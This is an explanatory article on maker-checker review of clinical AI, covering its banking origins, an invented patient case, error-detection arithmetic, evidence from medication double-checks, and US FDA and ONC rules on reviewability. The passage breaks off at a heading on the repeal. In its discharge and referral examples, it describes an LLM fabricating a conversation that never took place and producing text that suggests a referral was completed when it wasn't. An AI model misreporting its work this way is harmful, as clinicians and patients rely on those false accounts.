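# Maker-checker review of clinical AI in diagnosis support, discharge and care coordination

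## What maker-checker review is and where clinical AI uses it

Maker-checker review is a control in which one party, the maker, prepares a piece of work and a different party, the checker, examines it and must approve it before it takes effect. The checker can also change or reject the work. The name comes from banking, where one employee enters a payment and a colleague approves it before the money leaves the account. Hospitals and clinics now use much the same arrangement for artificial intelligence. Software suggests a diagnosis, drafts a discharge summary or prepares a referral, and a clinician looks at the result before anyone relies on it. Release is the step at which approved work takes effect, for example when the clinician signs a document or sends a message.

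Clinical writers seldom use the term "maker-checker". They write about human oversight, clinician review or, most often, the "clinician in the loop". The banking definition is more exact about what counts as a check, so it is a useful standard for assessing the clinical versions.

### Where the control comes from

The Reserve Bank of India's *Master Direction* (2017), a rulebook on information technology for non-bank finance companies, required at least two people to complete each transaction. The stated aims were to reduce errors and make information more reliable. It also required audit trails, or logs of who did what, which could serve as evidence in a dispute.

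Kayhan (2024), in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, describes how maker-checker review works on the American bank Citi's platforms for business customers. The maker creates a payment request, and the system passes it to a pool of checkers whom the customer has chosen in advance. No money moves until one of them verifies the request on a separate device and releases it. A checker can catch a mistyped account number, a payment that a fraudster talked the maker into, or one that a dishonest maker invented. Customers can limit the check to certain kinds of payment or to larger amounts, which keeps the number of requests manageable for their staff.

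Maker-checker review is based on a broader idea, separation of duties. *SoD*, an entry in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For example, the person who authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one. An organization can assign the roles in advance so that nobody holds both, or it can enforce the rule at the time of use by letting any authorized user take the first step and any other authorized user take the second. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a draft circulated to bank supervisors, named a lack of separation of duties as a major factor in banks' large losses in the preceding years.

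The full control therefore has four parts: two parties, duties divided so that neither can finish alone, approval before the work takes effect, and a record of both acts. Another glossary entry, NIST's *dual authorization*, adds that each of the two people must be able to detect an incorrect procedure in the task. This condition matters a great deal in medicine because approval from someone who cannot recognize an error does not make the work safer.

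### Medicine's older second checks

Medicine used second checks long before AI. Senior doctors co-sign trainees' notes or orders, and a second radiologist may reread a scan. For certain high-risk drugs, two nurses verify the patient and the medication before giving the dose. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found that double-checking varies widely in practice. Some nurses work through the details separately, while others hear a colleague's answer and confirm it. The record can look the same in both cases. It is still unsettled whether double-checking reduces errors at all.

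Staff can also disagree about what their signature confirms. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English hospital trusts, describes one trust where, under the policy, the second signature on an infusion confirmed the right patient, the right drug and the correct pump settings. Nurses there thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe.

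### What changes when the maker is software

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. Early systems ran mostly on hand-written rules, such as "if the patient takes drug A and the doctor orders drug B, show a warning." Much of the newer software uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text. An LLM can answer a doctor's question about a patient, summarize forty pages of notes or draft a reply to a patient's message.

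An agent is an LLM with tools. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes its core as a loop in which the model calls a tool, reads the result, decides what to do next, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. In a hospital, the tools might search the record, place a draft order or send a message.

Programmers who work with such agents also separate maker from checker, terms they borrowed from banking, but their checker is usually more software. Macedo examined fifty published designs for running coding agents and found that half relied mainly on a deterministic check, such as a pass-or-fail test, and only one relied mainly on a human. There is no such test for whether a discharge summary accurately describes a hospital stay, so in medicine people still do most of the checking.

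Reviewing AI drafts differs from co-signing a trainee's work because there are far more of them. A trainee writes a handful of summaries in a shift, but software can draft one for every discharged patient and a reply to every incoming message, while the clinicians who must read them have the same hours as before. *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors revising LLM answers to patients' questions, leaves open who should validate such outputs at scale. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, an analysis of AI documentation tools, argues that clinicians have a finite "verification budget" and that a tool loses its standing in an institution once checking it exceeds that budget.

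Errors are also harder to notice in an LLM's writing. A note that a person wrote in a hurry tends to look hurried, but an LLM's prose reads just as smoothly when it is wrong. The drafts in *Editing with AI* were fluent but often lacked context. The two main kinds of error are hallucinations, which are statements that the sources do not support, and omissions, which are pieces of relevant information that the draft leaves out. Omissions are probably harder to spot because there is nothing on the page to notice.

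Checkers also differ in how much they know about the work they review. A senior doctor who co-signs a trainee's note can ask the trainee for reasons, and has often examined the patient too. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, often with limited insight into how the software reached its conclusion. These clinicians can go back to the notes, the results and the patient. This makes the review independent, because they judge the basis of the output without relying mainly on the output itself, but it uses up some of the time that the software saved. If they instead judge the output by how sensible it looks, they risk automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily or to miss what the system did not flag. Researchers have studied this bias in trials of AI-assisted diagnosis.

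### One patient, three checks

Take an invented patient, Margaret Dunn, who is 72 and arrives at an emergency department breathless and with a slight fever.

A decision support tool reads Mrs Dunn's record and test results and puts pneumonia at the top of its list. The tool is the maker and the emergency doctor is the checker. The tool's suggestion doesn't affect her treatment until release, when the doctor enters a diagnosis and orders treatment based on it. If the doctor accepts pneumonia and it is wrong, Mrs Dunn gets antibiotics while a potentially fatal blood clot in her lung goes untreated. This doctor notices a swollen calf that nobody had recorded, orders a CT scan and finds the clot.

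Five days later she is ready to go home on an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely. The ward has stopped the ibuprofen she takes for her knees, because taking it with an anticoagulant raises the risk of serious bleeding. An LLM drafts her discharge summary from the notes. A junior doctor checks the draft and signs it, which releases it to her family doctor. The draft lists the new drug correctly but leaves out that the ibuprofen was stopped. It also records a conversation about the bleeding risk that never took place. If the junior doctor misses the omission, the family doctor may renew the ibuprofen, and the patient could bleed weeks later, somewhere nobody has seen the original notes.

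The CT scan also showed a small nodule in her lung, which needs another scan in three months. An agent prepares a referral to the chest clinic and a message telling Mrs Dunn to expect an appointment. The checker is a nurse who coordinates care for the ward, and release happens when the referral and message are sent. The error can lie outside the text, since a well-written referral may never reach the clinic. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a control system for coordination software, notes that staff already place referrals without confirmed receipt. An LLM can make this worse by producing text that suggests a step was completed when it wasn't. If the referral never arrives, Mrs Dunn will still wait for the appointment her message told her to expect, and if the nodule is a cancer, it will grow during the delay.

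### Advice, drafts and actions

A suggested diagnosis is advice, and the clinician decides whether to act on it. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical LLMs by what each may do. At the lower levels, the software explains a term or pulls a medication list out of a note. At the decision support level, it makes recommendations about a particular patient but does not place orders or change the record. This protects the clinician's authority, but the clinician must turn the advice into orders and messages by hand, which adds work and allows transcription errors.

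A discharge summary awaiting a signature is a draft, and so is an order or referral that an agent has queued. At Ye and colleagues' top level, agents under human supervision, software can prepare such drafts, but a clinician must review them before they go ahead. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) applies a similar rule to consultations, where the AI takes the patient's history but a primary care physician must review and authorize any individual advice before the patient receives it. Advice to a doctor has no effect if the doctor ignores it, but a doctor can sign a draft without reading it, and it then takes effect.

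In an action, the software itself writes to the record, books the slot or sends the message, and human review comes afterwards, if at all. This is often sampled review, in which someone examines a selected share of the outputs. Ye and colleagues foresee agents that carry out low-risk steps under policies approved in advance. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reserves its highest level of autonomy for software that runs a whole clinical workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, and judges that no system fully reaches it. An action can also be much smaller, such as Mrs Dunn's agent sending its own reassuring message, which the nurse would review only after it was sent.

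Small actions can do harm when repeated many times. One participant interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) warned about AI that puts patient histories straight into permanent records without oversight. Across enough patients, this person expected "terrible mistakes" that would severely affect lives. It also gets harder to track who did what. Ye and colleagues want a record of the data an agent read, the tools it called and the person who approved the result, but they report that systems built from many tools often cannot provide a complete one.

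*ClinGuard* applies banking's separation of duties to clinical AI. In Wu and colleagues' design, a language model extracts information and writes proposals, while separate, rule-based software handles authorization and execution. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorized clinician signs them. The team has so far demonstrated the design on past hospital records, not in live care.

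### What "clinician in the loop" leaves open

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. Medicine borrowed this approach from engineering and usually calls it "clinician in the loop", though the term does not always mean a separate check.

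Definitions differ. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) counts only human control while the software is running, such as a point where the agent must stop for confirmation, so a doctor who only reads the finished output would not qualify. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* uses the term for a clinician who reviews outputs before clinical action and can override them, which is much closer to the checker's role in banking.

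Using an LLM can also reduce the number of people involved without anyone mentioning it. The Indian rule required two individuals, as when a trainee drafts a summary and a senior doctor co-signs it. If an LLM drafts the summary and the trainee signs it, only one person is involved, although the step still looks like a check. If a doctor prompts the software, adjusts the wording and signs the result, the doctor is checking work they partly made.

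Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in The Lancet, argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce the review to a cursory approval. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, say that reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of the field, adds that the clinician should be able to inspect the underlying clinical information. A junior doctor who signs Mrs Dunn's summary with eleven others waiting is in the loop as most people use the phrase, even if the doctor hasn't opened her chart, which contains the note about the ibuprofen.

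## How much error a second check removes

Suppose the maker has an error rate *p*, the share of its outputs that are wrong, and the checker has a detection rate *d*, the share of those errors that it notices and corrects. The residual error, the share of outputs still wrong after the check, is *p*(1 − *d*).

Checkers also make mistakes of their own, as when a tired doctor "corrects" a dose that was right. If *f* is the share of correct outputs that the checker makes wrong, the full formula is:

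residual error = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

In an invented example, a hospital's software drafts 1,000 discharge summaries, and 5% of them contain an error. The doctors who review them catch 60% of the errors and introduce no new ones, so *f* is zero. They catch 30 of the 50 errors and miss 20, leaving a residual error of 2%.

Even a small *f* matters because it applies to the 950 good drafts. If the doctors spoiled 1% of those, they would add nine or ten errors, offsetting about a third of the errors they removed. At slightly over 3%, they would add as many errors as they removed.

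Real figures come from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where an LLM advised clinicians. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) report in *From model failure to system harm* that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and that 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation. That gives a *p* of 7.8%, a *d* of about 42% and a residual error of 4.6%. The estimate of *d* is rough because some of the other 48 recommendations may have dropped out without anyone recognizing them as harmful. Planting known errors, as researchers have done with AI-drafted patient messages, would measure *d* more cleanly.

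### Adding a second checker

Suppose a second doctor reviews the same 1,000 summaries independently of the first and also catches 60% of errors. She catches 12 of the remaining 20 and leaves 8.

*Independent Double Checks*, an article from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), calculates that a 10% error rate falls to 0.5% if a second person catches 95% of errors. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) extends this arithmetic to several checkers. If each checker independently catches 70% of errors, two catch 91% and three catch 97.3%.

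Two checks are independent only if the second doctor's chance of catching an error is the same whether or not the first doctor missed it. In practice, the errors that the first doctor missed are likely to be the hard ones. If the second doctor catches only a quarter of them, 15 errors remain, instead of the 8 that would remain if the checks were independent.

Testing the doctors separately would not reveal this problem. The second doctor could still catch 30 of the original 50 errors, a detection rate of 60%, even if the first doctor had also caught 25 of those 30. From the separate results, the hospital would expect 8 errors to remain after both checks, but 15 would remain.

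Checkers share blind spots partly because they work in the same conditions. ISMP separates one person's slips, such as a miscalculated dose, from errors with outside causes, such as a badly designed label. A second person will rarely repeat the slip but will see the same bad label. An omission in an AI draft is more like the bad label. Two doctors who read Mrs Dunn's discharge summary see the same tidy medication list without the stopped ibuprofen. Opening her chart won't help if the chart is wrong too.

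Checkers also influence each other. In ISMP's example, a nurse holds up a syringe, says it contains 5 units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it, so the colleague expects to see 5 units. An AI draft can affect every reader in this way because they see the answer before the evidence. ISMP also lists excessive trust in the person whose work is being checked, deference to senior staff, and the belief that someone else will catch any mistake.

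Cymek tested for social loafing, a drop in individual effort on shared work, in two laboratory experiments with about 60 people each. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. When the second members could not see the first members' marks, pairs found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%. Two independent people at 40% would find about 65%, so the pairs showed no loss from sharing the job. However, they raised more false alarms (*f* in the formula).

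In the other experiment, the second members saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but actually came from a script, which marked every target for three quarters of the session and then none. They spent less time on each image than first members did (7.0 seconds against 8.9). Even so, when Cymek combined the two members' own results for the last quarter, pairs found 67% of the targets.

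Cymek reviews an earlier document-checking experiment in which people who followed a highly reliable reviewer spent less time on the document and missed more errors, while people who followed a less reliable reviewer did not. This is a concern for clinical AI because users of a good tool learn that it is right most of the time.

### What each caught error costs

At two minutes each, a doctor takes about 33 hours to review 1,000 draft summaries. If the doctor catches 30 errors, that is a little over an hour for each. If the hospital then buys better software and the error rate falls to 0.5%, the doctor catches 3 errors in the same 33 hours, or one every 11 hours.

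| Illustrative case, 1,000 drafts | Errors made | Caught | Remaining | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error rate, one checker | 50 | 30 | 20 | 33 |
| 5%, plus an independent second checker | 50 | 42 | 8 | 67 |
| 5%, plus a second checker with shared blind spots | 50 | 35 | 15 | 67 |
| 0.5% error rate, one checker | 5 | 3 | 2 | 33 |

In this example, better software reduces errors more than review does. The better software leaves 5 errors without any review, while the worse software leaves 20 even after a doctor has read every draft. Reviewing the better software's drafts also leaves less room for harmful changes, since doctors who spoil just 3 of the 995 good drafts cancel out all the errors they catch. A hospital with the better software may well prefer to review only a sample, although a sample can only put an upper limit on the error rate and leaves errors in the unread drafts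 uncorrected.

### Whether people miss more when errors are rare

The last row of the table assumes that doctors still catch 60% of errors when errors are ten times rarer. Research on visual search suggests they might not, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

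Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, the team slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening queue, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. In the formula, *d* was 88% when cancers were common and 70% when they were rare.

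The two settings differed in other ways too. In the laboratory, for example, the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists' motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, but there was no reliable change in how well they could tell targets from other things. The shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Clinicians seldom get such immediate feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate this effect for them. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even shift the other way and flag more borderline cases. Smaller studies also tended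 to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias.

All of this research concerns looking for things in images, whereas a doctor who checks a discharge summary compares a text with a record, so the effect may differ in size. Still, a doctor whose last 200 drafts were fine would plausibly want stronger evidence before objecting to the next one. If *d* fell from 60% to 40% as the software improved, 33 hours of review would catch 2 errors.

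The low-prevalence effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one, mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. Planting test cases among real ones is a similar idea, but in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* it did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved.

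### Evidence from medication double-checks

Double-checking of medicines, which dates back to the 1960s in US hospitals, is the closest clinical case with a long research record. Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research up to October 2018 in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). They found 13 eligible studies and rated only three as good. None measured harm to patients. They concluded that there was little compelling evidence from hospitals that double-checking significantly reduces errors.

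The review includes three randomized trials. The largest, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on geriatric wards in Australia. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of about 29%. However, the researchers relied on voluntary reports for some types of error and probably missed many. A 2016 trial of 5,238 insulin injections also found fewer errors with double-checking, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for the same nurse giving many injections. Double-checking probably looked better than it was in this trial, because nurses in that group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the other group's charts.

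In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) planted two errors in the care of a simulated patient and observed 43 pairs of nurses. With a single check, 9% caught the wrong dose and 54% caught the wrong drug. With a double check, 33% caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong drug. The double-check group gave insulin and the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative, so some of the difference may be because nurses are more careful with insulin.

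These trials provide little evidence about independent checks, which are rare on real wards. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes an observational study of 298 nurses who gave more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of the doses. Nurses checked independently in about 1% of those cases and shared information during the check in 93%. The study found no link between double-checking and fewer or less severe errors.

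Westbrook's team then ran a simulation trial in which nurses did check independently. The 82 nurses, from two children's hospitals, prepared and gave medicines with planted errors, both under single-checking and in pairs. Single checks caught 66% of the errors and independent double-checks caught 78%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, double-checks would have caught about 89%. The second nurse therefore caught about a third of the errors that a single check misses, rather than the two thirds the simple formula predicts.

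Only the experienced nurses improved with a second checker, from 63% to 83%. Those with less than five years' experience did no better. Westbrook attributes this to social loafing and reports that individual nurses were 10% less likely to detect a planted error when they worked in pairs. Independent double-checking also added about five minutes per set of medicines, and nurses overwhelmingly said it was not feasible on a busy ward.

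Westbrook wants hospitals to drop mandatory double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She points to a US children's intensive care unit that dropped them for high-risk drugs and had no rise in errors over 40 months and 4,417 children. ISMP still recommends independent checks, but only for a few high-risk tasks. The trial partly supports both positions, because a second check caught more errors, but only when experienced nurses did it, and it took considerable time.

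How staff carry out a check can matter as much as how many people do it. In one simulation that ISMP cites, second nurses using a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, but 80% when the checklist included verifying the patient's identifiers. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, participants typically performed only one of the seven items in a proper double-check. To catch omissions in AI drafts, a hospital would probably do better to have doctors compare the medication list with the chart than to ask for a second signature.

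### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every error the same weight. Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that 1% to 4% of medication administration errors cause actual harm. If AI drafts were similar, the 30 errors caught in the example would include about one harmful error at most. A doctor could also reach a 60% detection rate by fixing wrong dates and spelling while missing every omitted drug. Estimating *p* and *d* separately for each type of error and weighting the results by severity would be better. But a check that rarely finds anything may still be worth having if it stops an occasional catastrophe, and studies of ordinary error rates are poorly suited to showing this.

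In the Kenyan evidence, the results for errors also differ from the results for patient outcomes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a later trial of 9,691 patients that found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that the investigators linked to the AI tool.

The example also leaves out time pressure. It holds the two minutes and the 60% constant, but a doctor with twelve summaries waiting may spend twenty seconds on each. Zhao and colleagues reviewed nurses' double-checking and found that interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse were among the main barriers. But ISMP cites a 2001 pharmacy study in which checkers caught 95% of planted errors regardless of workload.

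Finally, the formula treats *p* as fixed, but having a checker may change how the maker works. At a detection rate of 60%, the check leaves 40% of errors in place, so its whole benefit disappears if the maker makes two and a half times as many errors. In the example, the maker would make 125 errors instead of 50, and 50 would remain after review. The software works the same whether or not a doctor will read its drafts, but a hospital might accept a weaker tool because of the review, and a doctor who prompts the tool might take less care. A checker can also make the maker more careful. Cymek's first inspectors, who believed that a partner would see their marks, spent slightly longer on each image than people who worked alone, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

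## US federal rules on what the reviewing clinician must be able to see

In the United States, decision support software can avoid regulation as a medical device if it lets clinicians check the basis for its recommendations. The law then relies on the clinician as the checker. Software that does not allow this check is a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to provide evidence that it is safe and effective before it reaches the market.

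Congress created the test in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o) to the main federal law on drugs and devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads that section. FDA issued this guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on January 29. The guidance does not bind developers, who may satisfy the statute in other ways.

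### The four criteria

Under section 520(o)(1)(E), a software function is not a device if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
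3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they make a decision about a particular patient.

The first two criteria sort software by its inputs. A single blood glucose result is medical information, for example, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyzes them is a device. FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns. The third criterion allows a list of options, even a ranked one, but excludes software meant to replace or direct the clinician's judgment. Software that advises patients or their caregivers also fails this criterion and so meets the definition of a device.

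A product can have some functions that are devices and others that are not. A hospital that buys one system to read scans and suggest follow-up may therefore be buying both kinds of function.

### What the clinician needs in order to check

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. The software or labeling should also list the medical information the software needs and explain how staff should obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have. A doctor can then tell whether the tool suits the patient.

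The developer should also describe in plain language how it built and tested the algorithm. It should name the general method, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning, and describe the underlying data so that clinicians can judge whether the patients in it resemble their own. It should also report the results of validation studies and identify any groups in which the tool is untested or performs unevenly. FDA expects this even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary.

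The remaining item is that the output should show the relevant facts about the individual patient and what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data. FDA also thinks clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic, for example which criteria in a guideline the patient meets. When the tool suggests pneumonia for Mrs Dunn, the output might show that her record contains no examination of her legs. This would probably help the doctor more at that moment than a description of the training data.

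Two of FDA's examples show that whether a tool is a device can depend on what it discloses. One tool ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It is not a device because it provides the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings. Another tool ranks depression treatments in much the same way but is a device because it leaves out the full reports, the best-matching studies and the warnings.

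A large dataset does not make up for missing explanations. FDA describes a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The tool fails because clinicians cannot tell which information it takes from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The criterion in these examples is whether a clinician could judge the recommendation, which affects the detection rate, not how often the recommendation is wrong. The depression tool would still be a device even if it were right more often than the chemotherapy tool.

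LLMs make the fourth criterion harder to apply. The guidance mentions AI as one possible method, but none of its examples names a language model. An LLM that reads a whole chart has no short list of inputs to disclose. It can cite the passages it used for the doctor to check, but the citations may not explain why it ranked pneumonia above a blood clot.

### Why urgent uses fail

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion however well the developer documents it, because FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. Software that uses a radiologist's report to indicate whether a patient with a suspected stroke should go to a major stroke center is also a device, even though it never analyzes the scan.

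FDA bases this position partly on automation bias. It reasons that the bias increases in urgent situations because users cannot adequately consider other information. It therefore looks at both the urgency of the decision and the level of automation.

The guidance gives examples of urgent predictions but no cutoff in hours. It counts a prediction of a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours as urgent. It also counts a prediction that a heart failure patient will need hospital care, based on measurements such as daily heart rate, although a clinician might have longer to consider it.

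Whether Mrs Dunn's diagnosis tool is a device may depend on the setting. Software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values could meet all four criteria in an ordinary clinic, but it is probably a device if the developer intends it for breathless patients in an emergency department.

### When software may give a single answer

A specific diagnosis or treatment instruction still fails the third criterion. Under the 2026 guidance, however, FDA does not plan to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. This policy of enforcement discretion is weaker than a statutory exemption because FDA can revise its guidance without Congress.

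All seven of FDA's examples assign a role to a clinician. In three, the clinician is to review, revise and finalize a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, a summary of radiology findings, or a diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The diagnosis tool may show a single answer when the alternatives are highly improbable. The wording is looser in other examples; a clinician might only "consider" a suggested antibiotic, for example. Taken literally, "revise" would require changes even to a correct draft, so FDA presumably means that the clinician must be able to make changes.

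FDA pairs each example with a similar tool that it still intends to regulate. In one pair, software uses the history, symptom duration and documented findings of patients with chronic low back pain to assign each patient to a single care pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. FDA does not plan to enforce device requirements for this software, but it does plan to enforce them for similar software that handles acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency. Both tools may show the same recommendation, but the clinician treating chronic pain has time to reread the notes, examine the patient again and reconsider.

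A commentary in the National Law Review noted that FDA's January 6 version removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third criterion, but left at least one such reference, possibly by oversight. The January 29 correction deleted a reference to time-critical decisions. Software for urgent decisions still cannot benefit from the new policy, because it fails the fourth criterion and the policy excuses only a failure of the third.

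In the first of the two radiology examples, software turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed report summary, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines. FDA does not oversee this software if a clinician reviews, revises and finalizes the summary. In the second, the software also analyzes the image to produce the findings or make measurements, so it remains under FDA oversight.

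The statute treats image analysis as a device function however easily a clinician can check the result, so reviewability does not explain this second difference. A radiologist can look at the scan and may be better placed to check the software than most clinicians are to check a risk score. Software that finds the nodule on Mrs Dunn's CT scan would still be a device, while software that reads the radiologist's report and lists follow-up options could fall outside the definition.

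Other pairs turn on similar changes in timing or inputs:

| FDA does not plan to enforce device requirements | FDA still intends to regulate | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| The same cardiovascular estimate | Also uses genetic variants without established relevance | Unproven input |
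| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose an infection | Signal analysis |
| Recommends a treatment plan for cognitive impairment | Also analyzes PET scans | Image analysis |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | Urgency and type of data |

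FDA lists software that helps a clinician assemble discharge papers among its ordinary non-device examples, so this software does not depend on the new policy. It gathers possible care instructions after an operation, medication needs and follow-up instructions, and it must still meet the fourth criterion.

This example only partly fits the LLM that drafted Mrs Dunn's summary. The made-up conversation about bleeding risk is a claim about the past, not a recommendation whose basis the doctor could review. A warning about missing data might not have revealed the omitted ibuprofen either. The software could report a gap if it had no access to the note about stopping the drug, but if it read the note and left it out, no data was missing.

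### The argument over the looser policy

*FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* (McCarty, 2026) reports that the 2022 version "set a dismal record for pushback". There is a good case for allowing single answers. When only one drug is suitable, a rule that favors lists encourages developers to add options that no competent doctor would choose. The doctor then has to read and reject them, and the longer list does not explain the basis for any option. A ranked list can also steer a hurried doctor toward its first entry, much as a single answer would.

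Deciding whether only one option is appropriate is a clinical judgment, but the software applies it before the clinician sees anything. If Mrs Dunn's tool rated a blood clot as highly improbable, it could show pneumonia alone, and the doctor would not see an alternative that might have prompted a closer examination. Automation bias, FDA's reason for caution, could well be stronger when the screen shows only one option.

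FDA limits this risk by continuing to regulate software for urgent decisions and by requiring that clinicians be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations. These limits work better for some uses than for others. A doctor can check a recommended antibiotic against a published guideline in a minute or two. A missing diagnosis is harder to catch because the doctor has to think of it unprompted. If the software suggests pneumonia, its supporting information about pneumonia may not help the doctor think of a different diagnosis.

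### Review that is possible but not required

The four criteria concern what the developer intends the software to enable. They neither require a clinician to open the supporting information nor measure how often clinicians do. Even the condition that a clinician review, revise and finalize an output is part of FDA's description of the product. Duties to sign or approve records come from other sources, including hospital rules and state laws.

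FDA also sets no minimum detection rate or review time. The closest it comes is saying that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their product meets the fourth criterion. Such a test could show that clinicians are able to find and understand the basis for a recommendation, but not that they look for it at the end of a long shift.

In FDA's examples of software that does not count as a medical device, the expected user has enough time and training to understand the evidence. The developer makes this assumption about the product as a whole, but each hospital sets its staff's workload. A discharge summary is seldom urgent in FDA's sense, yet a junior doctor with eleven more to sign may have as little time to review it as an emergency doctor has to respond to an alarm. FDA's reasoning about time pressure applies to both, but the junior doctor's workload does not make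 the drafting software a device.

### A label for predictive tools

A second federal rule addressed disclosure more directly. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification program for electronic health record software. The program is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

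ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required developers to disclose information about predictive tools they supplied as part of certified software. HHS wanted clinical users to have "a consistent, baseline set of information" about these algorithms, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

The requirement took effect in January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the repeal, describes the 31 "source attributes" that the requirement covered. The attributes users could see included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. People often called this information a "model card" or compared it to a nutrition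 label. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools.

Much of this overlaps with what FDA recommends under its fourth criterion. But ONC's requirement did not depend on whether a tool was a device, and it covered matters that FDA's list leaves out, such as funding and plans for monitoring.

### The repeal

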